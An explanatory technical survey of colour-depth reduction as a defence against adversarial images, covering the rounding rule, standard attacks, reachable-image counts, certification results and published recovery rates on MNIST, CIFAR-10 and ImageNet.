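# Colour-depth reduction as a defence against adversarial images

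## Colour depth and adversarial examples

Colour-depth reduction is a defence for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It rounds every pixel to one of a few permitted values before the classifier processes the image, which is meant to remove an attacker's small changes. This can restore many correct answers when the attacker does not know about the rounding. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested a classifier on colour photographs altered by one of the strongest attacks then available. The classifier got every photograph wrong without rounding, but 84% right with 16 values per colour. Little of that protection remains when the attacker plans for the rounding, except on images that were nearly black and white to begin with. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and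 colleagues (2018) used their own attack and classifier and measured 6.7% accuracy on the same collection of photographs, also at 16 values per colour, compared with 75.4% on handwritten digits rounded to pure black and white.

### Storing and rounding a pixel

A greyscale image holds one number per pixel, usually a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Storing one of 256 possible values takes 8 bits. A colour image holds three such numbers per pixel, one each for the red, green and blue channels. This takes 24 bits per pixel, enough for about 16.8 million colours.

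Colour depth means bits per channel, so a "4-bit" defence leaves a colour image with 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 colours. Some papers count permitted values instead of bits. In the results of Chen and colleagues, for example, an entry for 8 means 8 values, or 3 bits.

Classifiers usually take pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, obtained by dividing by 255. For a value $x$ on that scale and a depth of $b$ bits, the rounding rule is

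$$T(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b - 1)\,x\big)}{2^b - 1}.$$

Multiplying stretches the range to 0 to $2^b - 1$, rounding gives the nearest whole number, and dividing shrinks the result back to the original range. The rule has $2^b$ possible outputs, called levels. The step between neighbouring levels is $255/(2^b - 1)$ on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel with the value 200, or $x = 0.784$, comes out as follows.

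| Bits per channel | Levels | Step (0 to 255 scale) | $(2^b-1)x$ | Rounded | Output (0 to 255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 24.31 | 24 | 197.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 36.4 | 5.49 | 5 | 182.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 255 | 0.78 | 1 | 255 |

At 3 bits, this pixel lies just below a rounding threshold, the midpoint between two levels. A pixel of 201 would have been rounded up to about 219.

The printed formulas for the defence differ, so anyone applying it should check which rule their code follows. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, gives a formula that rounds down instead of to the nearest level. This makes no difference to the pixel in the table at 5 or 3 bits, but at 1 bit it turns that pixel and every other pixel that is not pure white black. The slides from the conference talk by Xu and colleagues give the 1-bit rule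 as round(2x)/2, which produces three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) instead of two. The description in their paper matches the formula above.

Since the output stays on the 0 to 1 scale, the classifier does not need to change. If $F$ is the classifier, the defended system computes $F(T(x))$ instead of $F(x)$. Xu and colleagues rightly say this adds almost no work, since the rounding step $T$ takes one multiplication, one rounding and one division per channel, and no training. A defender can also continue training $F$ on rounded images. The retrained model often recovers some of the accuracy lost to rounding, but the defence then loses its main convenience, which is that it works without training.

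### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person still sees the same thing. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines it with two classifiers, the machine $f_1$ and a human annotator $f_2$. An altered version $x^*$ of an image $x$ is adversarial if $f_1(x^*) \neq f_1(x)$, $f_2(x^*) = f_2(x)$, and the two images are within a set distance of each other as the human perceives them.

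Human perception is hard to put into a formula, so experimenters nearly always replace it with a limit on the numerical size of the perturbation $z = x^* - x$. They measure that size with one of three norms:

- $L_\infty = \max_i |z_i|$, the largest change to any single value. An attacker limited in this norm may alter every value in the image, each by up to the limit.
- $L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$, the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images.
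- $L_0$, the number of entries that differ at all, however large the differences. For images, papers usually count pixels.

The norms can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.031, an $L_2$ size of about 1.74 and an $L_0$ count of 1,024 pixels. Changing one channel of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in all three norms. The single-pixel change is far larger than the uniform shift by $L_\infty$ but far smaller by $L_0$. A defence that works under one norm may therefore fail under another.

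The largest perturbation that a test allows is its budget, written $\epsilon$. A budget means little without its norm and scale. Two scales are common, 0 to 255 and 0 to 1, and a budget of 8 on the first is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. Chen and colleagues use both in one paragraph, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits (76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale) and of 2 for an ordinarily trained classifier of colour photographs (about 0.008 on the 0 to 1 scale).

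*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of small changes, such as two grey values in 255, to the number of inputs. Suppose that part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even though each pixel still changes by only $\epsilon$, so many invisible changes can add up to a large shift in the sum.

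Two percentages summarise most experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Experimenters cannot try every perturbation, so they report accuracy under the attacks they ran. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

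### How the attacks work

Most attacks start from the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. The loss is a number used in training that grows as the classifier's answers get worse, and the gradient shows which way to change each pixel value to increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step in that direction and changes every value by the full budget: $x^* = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and clips the image back into the budget after each step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in its usual form, is BIM from a random starting point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each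 of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became a standard test.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong class, and has a version for each of the three norms. On colour photographs, Xu and colleagues found that FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image and succeeded 85% of the time, with an average $L_2$ distortion of 0.86. The $L_2$ version of CW took about 10 seconds per image but succeeded every time with a distortion of only 0.29, even though it was targeted, meaning it had to produce a particular wrong class. FGSM was untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. The same experiments included DeepFool, which minimises $L_2$ distortion, and the Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes few pixels by a large amount.

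Rounding affects these attacks even at 8 bits. CW treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores whole numbers, so saving the image can weaken perturbations as small as CW's. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) therefore counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding to 8 bits. When rounding weakened an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, and the repair never failed. An evaluation that skips this check may count as successes images that can't be saved as 8-bit files.

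### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, or attacks a substitute network and hopes the same images also fool the real one. A white-box attacker has access to the network itself, including its gradients. White-box attacks are usually stronger. The hardened digit classifier built by Mądry and colleagues stayed above 95% accuracy under attacks transferred from other networks, but fell to about 89% under white-box attacks. Their classifier for colour photographs reached 64% and 46% respectively.

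"White-box" is ambiguous when a defence combines a classifier $F$ with a rounding step $T$. Chen and colleagues reserve the term for attackers who know both, and call an attacker who knows only $F$ grey-box. Xu and colleagues use it in their main experiments for attacks on $F$ by an attacker who does not know that the images are rounded. It is safer to distinguish an unaware attack, made on the classifier without regard to the rounding, from an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so an adaptive attacker usually relies on an approximation known as BPDA. Anyone judging a claim that colour-depth reduction works should first find out which kind of attack the defence was tested against.

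The usual yardstick for such claims is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem in two layers,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss on image $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep that loss small. Every round of training needs fresh attacks, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this at least doubles the computation. Because adversarial training changes the classifier and rounding changes the input, a defender can use both, and several experiments test the combination.

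### Where the idea came from

An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer to two inputs that differ by less than this precision. Colour-depth reduction extends the argument by making the data coarser on purpose, so that larger perturbations also fall below the data's precision.

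Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2016) reported an early test in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, which proposed adversarial images as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. They needed perturbations that a bot could not filter out. Handwritten digits were useless for this because setting every pixel to black or white, according to which side of 128 it fell on, cancelled 97.6% of FGSM perturbations and 95% of those from a slower optimisation attack, in tests on 1,000 images. Thresholding did not work in general on natural colour photographs, so Osadchy and colleagues built their puzzles from those.

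Xu and colleagues gave the defence its usual form in 2017 as part of feature squeezing, which also includes blurring. They reasoned that reducing the number of possible images would leave an attacker less room to search. They used both techniques mainly to detect attacks and did not recommend either as a defence on its own. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reported successful adaptive attacks on feature squeezing. Researchers still use colour-depth reduction as a point of comparison. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), for example, compares a new defence with 3-bit rounding, JPEG compression and adversarial training.

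### The image collections

The difference that Osadchy and colleagues encountered between digits and photographs recurs throughout the evidence. The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues describe them as essentially binary, with each pixel recording ink or no ink. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a histogram of the pixel values, which has peaks near 0 and 1. So few values lie in between that reducing the images to pure black and white hardly affects a classifier. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format and is somewhat harder to classify.

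CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and ships. The figures of 84% and 6.7% above come from this dataset. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has about 51,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign in varying light. Chen and colleagues left out its darkest images, on which attacks are easier, so their GTSRB results probably overstate slightly how well every defence works. The version of ImageNet that most tests use has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, typically resized to 224 by 224 pixels.

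Photographs fill the brightness range much more evenly than images of digits do. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) contrast the near-binary pixels of MNIST with the continuous spread of CIFAR-10. They note that the same adversarial training gives 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, but 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about a tenth of that budget. Chen and colleagues counted about 4 million distinct colours in the CIFAR-10 training images and plotted samples of them by their red, green and blue values. The colours are concentrated along the line of greys but form no separate clusters. A rounding threshold at 0.5 falls in an almost empty part of MNIST's brightness range, but CIFAR-10 has no such gap, so some pixels will lie close to the thresholds wherever they are placed.

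## How much of a perturbation rounding removes

Xu and colleagues originally argued for rounding on the grounds that "feature input spaces are often unnecessarily large" and that the excess gives an attacker many chances to find an image that fools the classifier. Rounding merges many inputs into one, so it should leave fewer of those chances. They expected it to reduce accuracy only slightly, since people have no trouble recognising most black-and-white pictures. At 1 bit per channel, a grey pixel can take only 2 of the original 256 values, and a colour pixel only 8 of about 16.8 million.

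Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, extended the count to whole images. A greyscale image of $N$ by $N$ pixels has $2^{8N^2}$ possible versions at 8 bits and $2^{bN^2}$ at $b$ bits, so rounding MNIST digits to 1 bit reduces the number of possible images from $2^{6272}$ to $2^{784}$. They also argued that coarser values raise the minimum perturbation needed to move an image from one class to another.

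This second claim is mistaken because rounding raises the smallest change that can appear in the classifier's input, but not the smallest change an attacker has to make. Under the rule that Panda and colleagues used, the 2-bit thresholds are 64, 128 and 192, and a pixel of 63 becomes 32 while a pixel of 64 becomes 96. An attacker who adds 1 to a pixel of 63 therefore changes the classifier's input by 64.

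### Possible images and reachable images

An attacker who has one particular photograph to disguise is limited to the reachable set, which is all the rounded images the attacker can produce from that photograph within the budget. The total number of images at a given depth therefore matters little to the attacker.

An example from Xu and colleagues shows that rounding can remove nearly all possible images and still leave an attacker able to reach every one that remains. An image in which every pixel is close to 0.5 looks plain grey. By setting each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, a change of about 0.01, an attacker can make the image round to any 1-bit image. A plain grey image is an unusual starting point, and Xu and colleagues expected their detector to catch this attack easily.

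Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker can change every value independently, so the reachable set contains every combination of the levels within reach of each value. Its size is the product of the number of reachable levels for each value in the image. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) described this set early on, in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, as the "adversarial example space".

A value can change level only if a rounding threshold lies within $\epsilon$ of it. Thresholds are one step apart, so if the values in an image are evenly spread, the share that can change level is $2\epsilon$ divided by the step, up to 100%. The table shows the results for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale.

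| Bits per channel | Step | Values that can change level | Possible images | Reachable images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 6% | $2^{3072}$ | $2^{190}$ |
| 2 | 85 | 19% | $2^{6144}$ | $2^{580}$ |
| 3 | 36.4 | 44% | $2^{9216}$ | $2^{1350}$ |
| 4 | 17 | 94% | $2^{12288}$ | $2^{2900}$ |
| 5 | 8.2 | 100% | $2^{15360}$ | $2^{4700}$ |
| 8 (no rounding) | 1 | 100% | $2^{24576}$ | $2^{12500}$ |

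At 4 bits, the only safe values are the 16 out of 256 that sit exactly on a level (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255). At 5 bits, the perturbation can push most values across a threshold in either direction.

So Xu and colleagues were right that rounding takes away most of the attacker's options. But about $2^{2900}$ images remain, a number with more than 870 digits, and the attacker needs only one that is misclassified. Cai and colleagues, who worked at 4 bits, thought the set of rounded images was small enough that strong and weak attacks would probably often produce the same one. That could happen if both attacks push nearly every value in the same direction, but the size of the set does not make it likely.

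Even when an attacker has few possible images to choose from, the classifier can get one of them wrong. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, studied software that reads text, which typically converts a scan to pure black and white before classifying it. They attacked the black-and-white image directly by flipping pixels. An image of $d$ pixels has only $d$ versions that differ by one flip, yet in many cases a single flip made Tesseract, a widely used open-source text reader, mistake one English word for another.

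The SCAR attack needs no gradients. It tries flipping pixels, keeps a flip that lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and repeats until the answer changes. It considers only pixels on the border between black and white, where a flip is hard to notice. To save queries, it first tries the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large effect in the previous round.

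Balkanski and colleagues also proved that black-and-white images can be less fragile than this. For $m$ classes, there is a linear classifier under which every class contains at least one image that withstands $d/4 - \sqrt{2d \log m}/2$ flips. With ten classes and MNIST-sized images, that is about 166 of 784 pixels. The guarantee for images drawn at random is much weaker, an average of $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips under a suitable two-class classifier, or 3.5 pixels at the same size. Robustness therefore depends much more on how the classifier labels the two-level images than on the restriction to two levels itself.

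### What happens to a pixel that crosses

The number of reachable images also doesn't measure how far apart they are. A pixel that crosses a rounding threshold moves by a whole step, however little the attacker changed it. An attacker with a budget of 8 can therefore change a pixel in the classifier's input by 17 at 4 bits and by 85 at 2 bits.

Rounding thus makes fewer pixels change and makes each of them change more. On average, these two effects cancel. Suppose that the step is 17 and the attacker brightens every pixel by 2. A pixel crosses only if it lies within 2 grey values below a threshold, which is true of 2 pixels in 17 if the values are evenly spread. Those 2 pixels move by 17 and the other 15 stay where they are, so the average change is $2 \times 17/17 = 2$, exactly what the attacker put in. For any shift $\delta$ no larger than the step $s$,

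$$\mathbb{E}\,[T(x+\delta) - T(x)] = \frac{\delta}{s}\cdot s + \Big(1-\frac{\delta}{s}\Big)\cdot 0 = \delta.$$

Rounding increases the perturbation's $L_2$ norm. The average squared change goes from $\delta^2$ to $\delta s$, so the norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{s/\delta}$, which is about 2.9 in the example.

For a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights, this is close to the whole story. After rounding, the expected shift in the score is still the $\epsilon m n$ that Goodfellow and colleagues derived for $n$ values with weights of average size $m$. If the weights are all of similar size and the pixels cross independently of one another, the actual shift varies around that figure by a fraction of about

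$$\sqrt{\frac{s-\epsilon}{n\,\epsilon}}.$$

With a step of 17 and a budget of 2, this is 5% for a CIFAR-10 photograph and less than 1% for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The effect of rounding averages out more completely in larger images.

Knowing about the rounding would not help the attacker here either. Rounding never reverses the order of two values, so the best possible attack is still to push every value as far as the budget allows, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If an adaptive attack does better against a real network than an unaware attack that uses the full $L_\infty$ budget, and both have the same budget, the cause must be the network's nonlinearity or a flaw in the unaware attack.

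The test by Xu and colleagues, in which rounding to 16 levels restored 84% of answers, shows that real networks depart from this description. One likely reason is that the early layers of an image classifier combine values only within small patches. A patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels has 27 values, which is too few for the averaging to work well. By the formula above, the shift in their sum varies by about 53%.

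Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, so they usually cross a rounding threshold together or not at all. At 4 bits, there are thresholds at 93.5 and 110.5. If the attacker adds 2 to a patch of sky with the value 100, its rounded value does not change, but the same addition to a patch at 92 raises the rounded value by 17. The network's early layers therefore receive a pattern quite unlike the one the attacker computed, even if the average perturbation over the whole image is the same. An attack that looks for the smallest workable perturbation leaves little margin for such changes and may fail after rounding.

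The scrambling acts like noise, and noise is a weak defence against an attacker who can allow for it. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that random noise with an average of zero has, in expectation, no effect on a weighted sum. A digit classifier they trained with random noise of the same size as the attack still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary classifier and 17.9% for one trained on attacked images.

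In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured how rounding changes the size of a perturbation, although they rounded signals inside a network instead of pixels. They passed 128 CIFAR-10 photographs and their attacked versions through the first layer of a trained network and compared the relative $L_2$ distance between clean and attacked outputs, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance for small perturbation budgets but increased it for budgets above about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale.

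The calculation for evenly spread values predicts an increase at small budgets too. Lin and colleagues found a reduction there, probably because the first layer's outputs are not evenly spread. The layer replaces every negative output with exactly 0, which is itself a level. For pixel rounding, a perturbation should be compared with the step, and 8 is nearly half the step of 17. Lin and colleagues instead attributed the success of pixel rounding to 8 being small compared with the full range of 255.

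### Why handwritten digits are different

Rounding preserves the average change only if some pixels are close enough to a threshold to cross it, and MNIST has few such pixels. Xu and colleagues noted that with two levels and the threshold at 0.5, a shift of 0.3 changes no pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. In an image with evenly spread values, a shift of that size could change 60% of pixels. Chen and colleagues found that in the median MNIST image, an attacker can change the level of only about 47 of the 784 pixels, or 6%. An $L_\infty$ attack on a digit usually looks like a faint grey haze over the black background, and rounding removes that haze completely.

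Rounding protects only against small changes to a pixel's value. An $L_0$ attack that turns a few black pixels white pushes each one across the threshold, so rounding to 1 bit leaves them white.

Chen and colleagues developed the contrast between digits and photographs into a general account of when rounding can work. They treat two images as equivalent if they round to the same output. The images within the attacker's budget then fall into a number of equivalence classes, one for each member of the reachable set. Their argument has three steps:

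1. An ordinarily trained classifier has small pockets of wrong answers all around a typical image, which is why tiny perturbations succeed.
2. To preserve accuracy, the rounding has to keep its equivalence classes small, so a large number of them fit within the budget.
3. With so many classes to choose from, the attacker can very probably find one whose rounded image falls in a pocket.

For some classification tasks, no number of levels gives both accuracy and robustness. In one example, each image is a single pixel, and the range from 0 to 1 is divided into ten equal intervals that belong alternately to class A and class B. With two levels, each level covers five intervals, three of one class and two of the other, so no classifier can be more than 60% accurate. With ten levels, one per interval, a classifier can be perfectly accurate, but a shift of just over 0.05 can push almost any pixel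 into a neighbouring interval of the other class.

The true classes in the example alternate, so even a perfect classifier without rounding would fail under a shift of that size. In a photograph, the true class stays the same within the perturbation budget, and only the classifier alternates between correct and incorrect labels. A rounding rule that happened to land on the correctly labelled points could then be both accurate and robust. Chen and colleagues argue that this is improbable because rounding applies the same simple rule to every pixel, while the pockets of error are irregular. Their argument is plausible, but they don't estimate the probability.

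They did measure how many equivalence classes an attacker can reach. Their statistic is

$$\frac{1}{d}\log_k \prod_{i=1}^{d} |C_i|,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels, $k$ is the number of permitted values and $|C_i|$ is the number of those values within reach of pixel $i$. The median for MNIST was about 0.06, with 784 pixels and two values. The paper gives the resulting number of classes as about 47, but by its own formula 47 is the exponent, and the number of classes is $2^{47}$, or about 140 trillion. The number of pixels that can change is 47, as the paper also says.

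The CIFAR-10 experiments used 300 whole colours chosen from the dataset instead of evenly spaced levels. The median was about 0.27, which gives $300^{276}$, or roughly $2^{2270}$. Correcting the MNIST figure from 47 to $2^{47}$ weakens the contrast between the two datasets, but the CIFAR-10 figure is still enormously larger.

The same account may explain why retraining worked poorly on new images. When Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked and rounded images, it was nearly 100% robust on the training images but no more than 50% robust on new ones. They suggest that training corrects the labels of the rounded images reachable from the training set, which may be quite different from those reachable from a new photograph.

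### When rounding provably works

Chen and colleagues call a dataset separable if its pixel values form clusters so far apart that no perturbation within the budget can move a pixel from one cluster to another. They proved that rounding works in an idealised separable case, where every image starts with only a few true colours, at least $\Gamma$ apart, and natural variation then moves each pixel by at most $\Gamma/8$. The defender does not know the true colours but has a palette in which each entry is within $\nu$ of one of them, where $\nu$ is less than $\Gamma/16$. Rounding to this palette then cancels any attack with a budget of up to $5\nu$.

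This holds because the three errors add up to less than half the gap between true colours. Natural variation contributes at most $2\Gamma/16$, the attack less than $5\Gamma/16$ and the palette error less than $\Gamma/16$, for a total below $8\Gamma/16$. A pixel is therefore always closer to its own palette entry than to any other. Under the theorem, cleaning replaces an attack of size $5\nu$ with a fixed colour distortion of at most $\nu$, and the classifier still has to label the picture correctly despite that distortion.

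For black and white on the 0 to 1 scale, $\Gamma$ is 1, and the theorem covers budgets up to about 0.31, close to the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Real digits do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because some of their pixels are greys more than 1/8 from both black and white.

For images that do not fit the ideal, Chen and colleagues check each one separately. Let $c^*$ be the palette value nearest to a pixel $x_i$. An attack within the budget leaves the pixel at most $|x_i - c^*| + \epsilon$ from $c^*$ and at least $|x_i - c| - \epsilon$ from any other value $c$. The pixel can therefore switch to $c$ only if

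$$|x_i - c| < |x_i - c^*| + 2\epsilon,$$

leaving aside exact ties. Suppose that the budget is 0.3 and the permitted values are 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.15 is 0.15 from black and 0.85 from white. Since 0.85 is more than 0.15 + 0.6, the pixel must stay black. A pixel of 0.25 is 0.75 from white, which is less than 0.25 + 0.6, so it can go either way.

Let $S(x)$ be the set of images formed by every combination of the rounded values each pixel can take within the perturbation budget. This set contains every rounded image an attack can produce, so if the classifier labels all its members correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. The image is then certified. The share of certified test images is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound.

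$S(x)$ doubles in size with every pixel that can round to either of two values, so Chen and colleagues gave up on an image when the set exceeded a limit of between $2^{25}$ and $2^{30}$ members. Their results for 10,000 MNIST test images are below.

| Budget (0 to 1 scale) | Certified | Failed | Too many images to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.10% | 1.90% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
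| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

This is a strong result for a budget of 0.1, since the best certified figure cited from other methods was 94.18%, from a considerably more complicated technique. For greyscale images, $S(x)$ is exactly the set of reachable rounded images, so each failure is a real weakness. Robust accuracy on this test set therefore lies between 96.43% and 97.73%. Adversarial training probably contributed to this result, since the 98.1% accuracy at zero budget matches that of the adversarially trained network in the same study, not the ordinary one.

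At 0.3 the certificate covers only 4.31% of images. For another 95.67% the set was too large to check, so the defence may still work on them. Chen and colleagues' attack on the combined defence at this budget left accuracy at about 97%, so the true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between 4% and 97%.

To extend the result from the test images to MNIST-like digits in general, they allowed for sampling error and reported lower bounds, with 99% confidence, of 94.97% at a budget of 0.1 and 4.24% at 0.3. Their formula reduces the certified share by 1.5 per cent of its value, but Hoeffding's inequality, on which they base it, requires subtracting 1.5 percentage points. Correcting this barely changes the bound at 0.1, which becomes 94.9%, but lowers the bound at 0.3 to 2.8%.

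An image can also be certified without checking every reachable image one at a time. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, translated the problem into logic and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. The conditions describe the levels each pixel can take, how the network computes its answer, and that the answer is wrong. If they can all hold, the solver returns an adversarial example, and if they cannot, the image is certified. Because the solver can rule out huge groups of images at once, a large reachable set does not necessarily prevent certification.

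The method requires a network whose weights and internal signals are themselves rounded to one of two values (the weights may also be zero). Jia and Rinard obtained exact results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, between 338 and 2,441 times faster than an exact checker for conventional networks of the same design.

The rounding step for robust networks was set to $2\epsilon$. By the arithmetic above, if pixel values are evenly spread, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can push essentially any of them across a threshold, so the rounding gives almost no protection. Its purpose is to leave most pixels only two possible levels, which keeps the logic problem manageable.

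### Whether rounding also weakens the classifier

The analysis so far assumes that rounding affects only the attacker's choices, not the classifier. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressing an image also makes the classifier easier to fool, because losing information shrinks the region around the image that the classifier labels correctly, so a smaller change can produce a wrong label. The paper tests JPEG and two methods that rebuild an image from its main components, but not colour-depth reduction.

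In their main experiments, they compress the image before the attacker alters it, whereas a rounding defence processes the image after the attack. The order matters a great deal. When they tested a CIFAR-100 classifier (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes), applying JPEG after an FGSM attack raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the paper's headline comparison, at a budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, accuracy is 23.4% under ordinary FGSM and 8.5% when JPEG comes first. But in its results table, accuracy under ordinary FGSM at that budget is 10.0%, and in a further table the 10.0% and 8.5% appear at a budget of 0.06. In that further table, compressing first lowers accuracy under FGSM by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points, and the gap narrows as the budget grows, contrary to the text's claim that it widens. The results for six adversarially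 trained networks are more consistent, with JPEG lowering accuracy under PGD by 4.5 to 8.2 points. Some of that loss may be because JPEG lowers accuracy even on unattacked images, an effect this comparison does not isolate.

The paper's theoretical argument does not apply to rounding. It assumes that a small change to the image always produces a proportionately small change in the compressed version, but at every rounding threshold the slightest change shifts the output by a whole step. The inequality also appears to be reversed. If the classifier's scores can change only at a limited rate, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least a certain size to alter the answer. This guarantees a minimum level of robustness, but Evans and colleagues present it as a maximum.

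One of their measurements is more relevant because they compressed the images after altering them, as in a rounding defence. They took 100 correctly classified images, made a grid of slightly altered versions of each, compressed every version and recorded how many the classifier still got right. The share it got right fell steadily as the JPEG quality dropped from 95 to 10.

Rounding could well have a similar effect. Even without an attack, rounding to 4 bits moves a value by up to 8, as much as a budget of 8 allows, and this may push some images closer to a wrong answer. The drop in clean accuracy at low colour depths shows that rounding alone causes some images to be misclassified. However, Evans and colleagues did not train their networks further on the compressed images, so part of the shrinkage may be due to unfamiliar input. A defender could reduce that part by retraining the classifier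 on rounded images.

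## Testing against attacks that ignore the rounding

The simplest test of a rounding defence uses an attack that does not account for the rounding. The experimenter takes images that the classifier labels correctly without rounding, alters them to fool that classifier, and saves them at 8 bits per channel. They then round the saved images to the chosen depth, classify them again and count the correct labels.

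The count needs a baseline, because attacks fail on some images even when there is no defence. If the bare classifier gets 15 of 100 attacked images right and the defended one gets 21, rounding has recovered a net six images. (The figure is net because rounding can also spoil an image that the attack had failed to change.)

### Recovery rates for eleven attacks

Xu and colleagues ran this test on a seven-layer network for MNIST, a large network (DenseNet) for CIFAR-10, and a small network common on phones (MobileNet) for ImageNet. For each data set, they attacked the first 100 images that the network classified correctly. Some attacks were too slow to run on more images, and the slowest took 16 minutes per ImageNet image.

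The tests used eleven attacks. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. JSMA and the three versions of CW were targeted, and each ran twice, once targeting the class numbered immediately after the correct one and once targeting the class the classifier rated least likely. DeepFool is missing for MNIST because it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA is missing for ImageNet because it ran out of memory. Each entry below gives the percentage of attacked images classified correctly before and after rounding.

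| Attack | MNIST, 1 bit | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ImageNet, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54 → 92 | 15 → 21 | 1 → 5 |
| BIM | 9 → 87 | 8 → 29 | 0 → 4 |
| CW $L_\infty$, next class | 0 → 100 | 0 → 69 | 0 → 66 |
| CW $L_\infty$, least likely | 0 → 100 | 0 → 74 | 0 → 79 |
| DeepFool | – | 2 → 72 | 11 → 44 |
| CW $L_2$, next class | 0 → 83 | 0 → 84 | 10 → 84 |
| CW $L_2$, least likely | 0 → 66 | 0 → 84 | 3 → 82 |
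| CW $L_0$, next class | 0 → 0 | 0 → 7 | 0 → 38 |
| CW $L_0$, least likely | 0 → 0 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 67 |
| JSMA, next class | 27 → 50 | 0 → 23 | – |
| JSMA, least likely | 40 → 49 | 0 → 20 | – |

Few MNIST pixels fall between black and white, and the $L_\infty$ attacks changed no pixel by more than about 0.3, so the results are largely as expected with a rounding threshold of 0.5. The $L_2$ version of CW spreads its changes less evenly. Its largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.66 when the target was the next class and 0.73 when it was the least likely class. Those changes are large enough to move a black pixel over the threshold, and rounding recovered fewer of those images.

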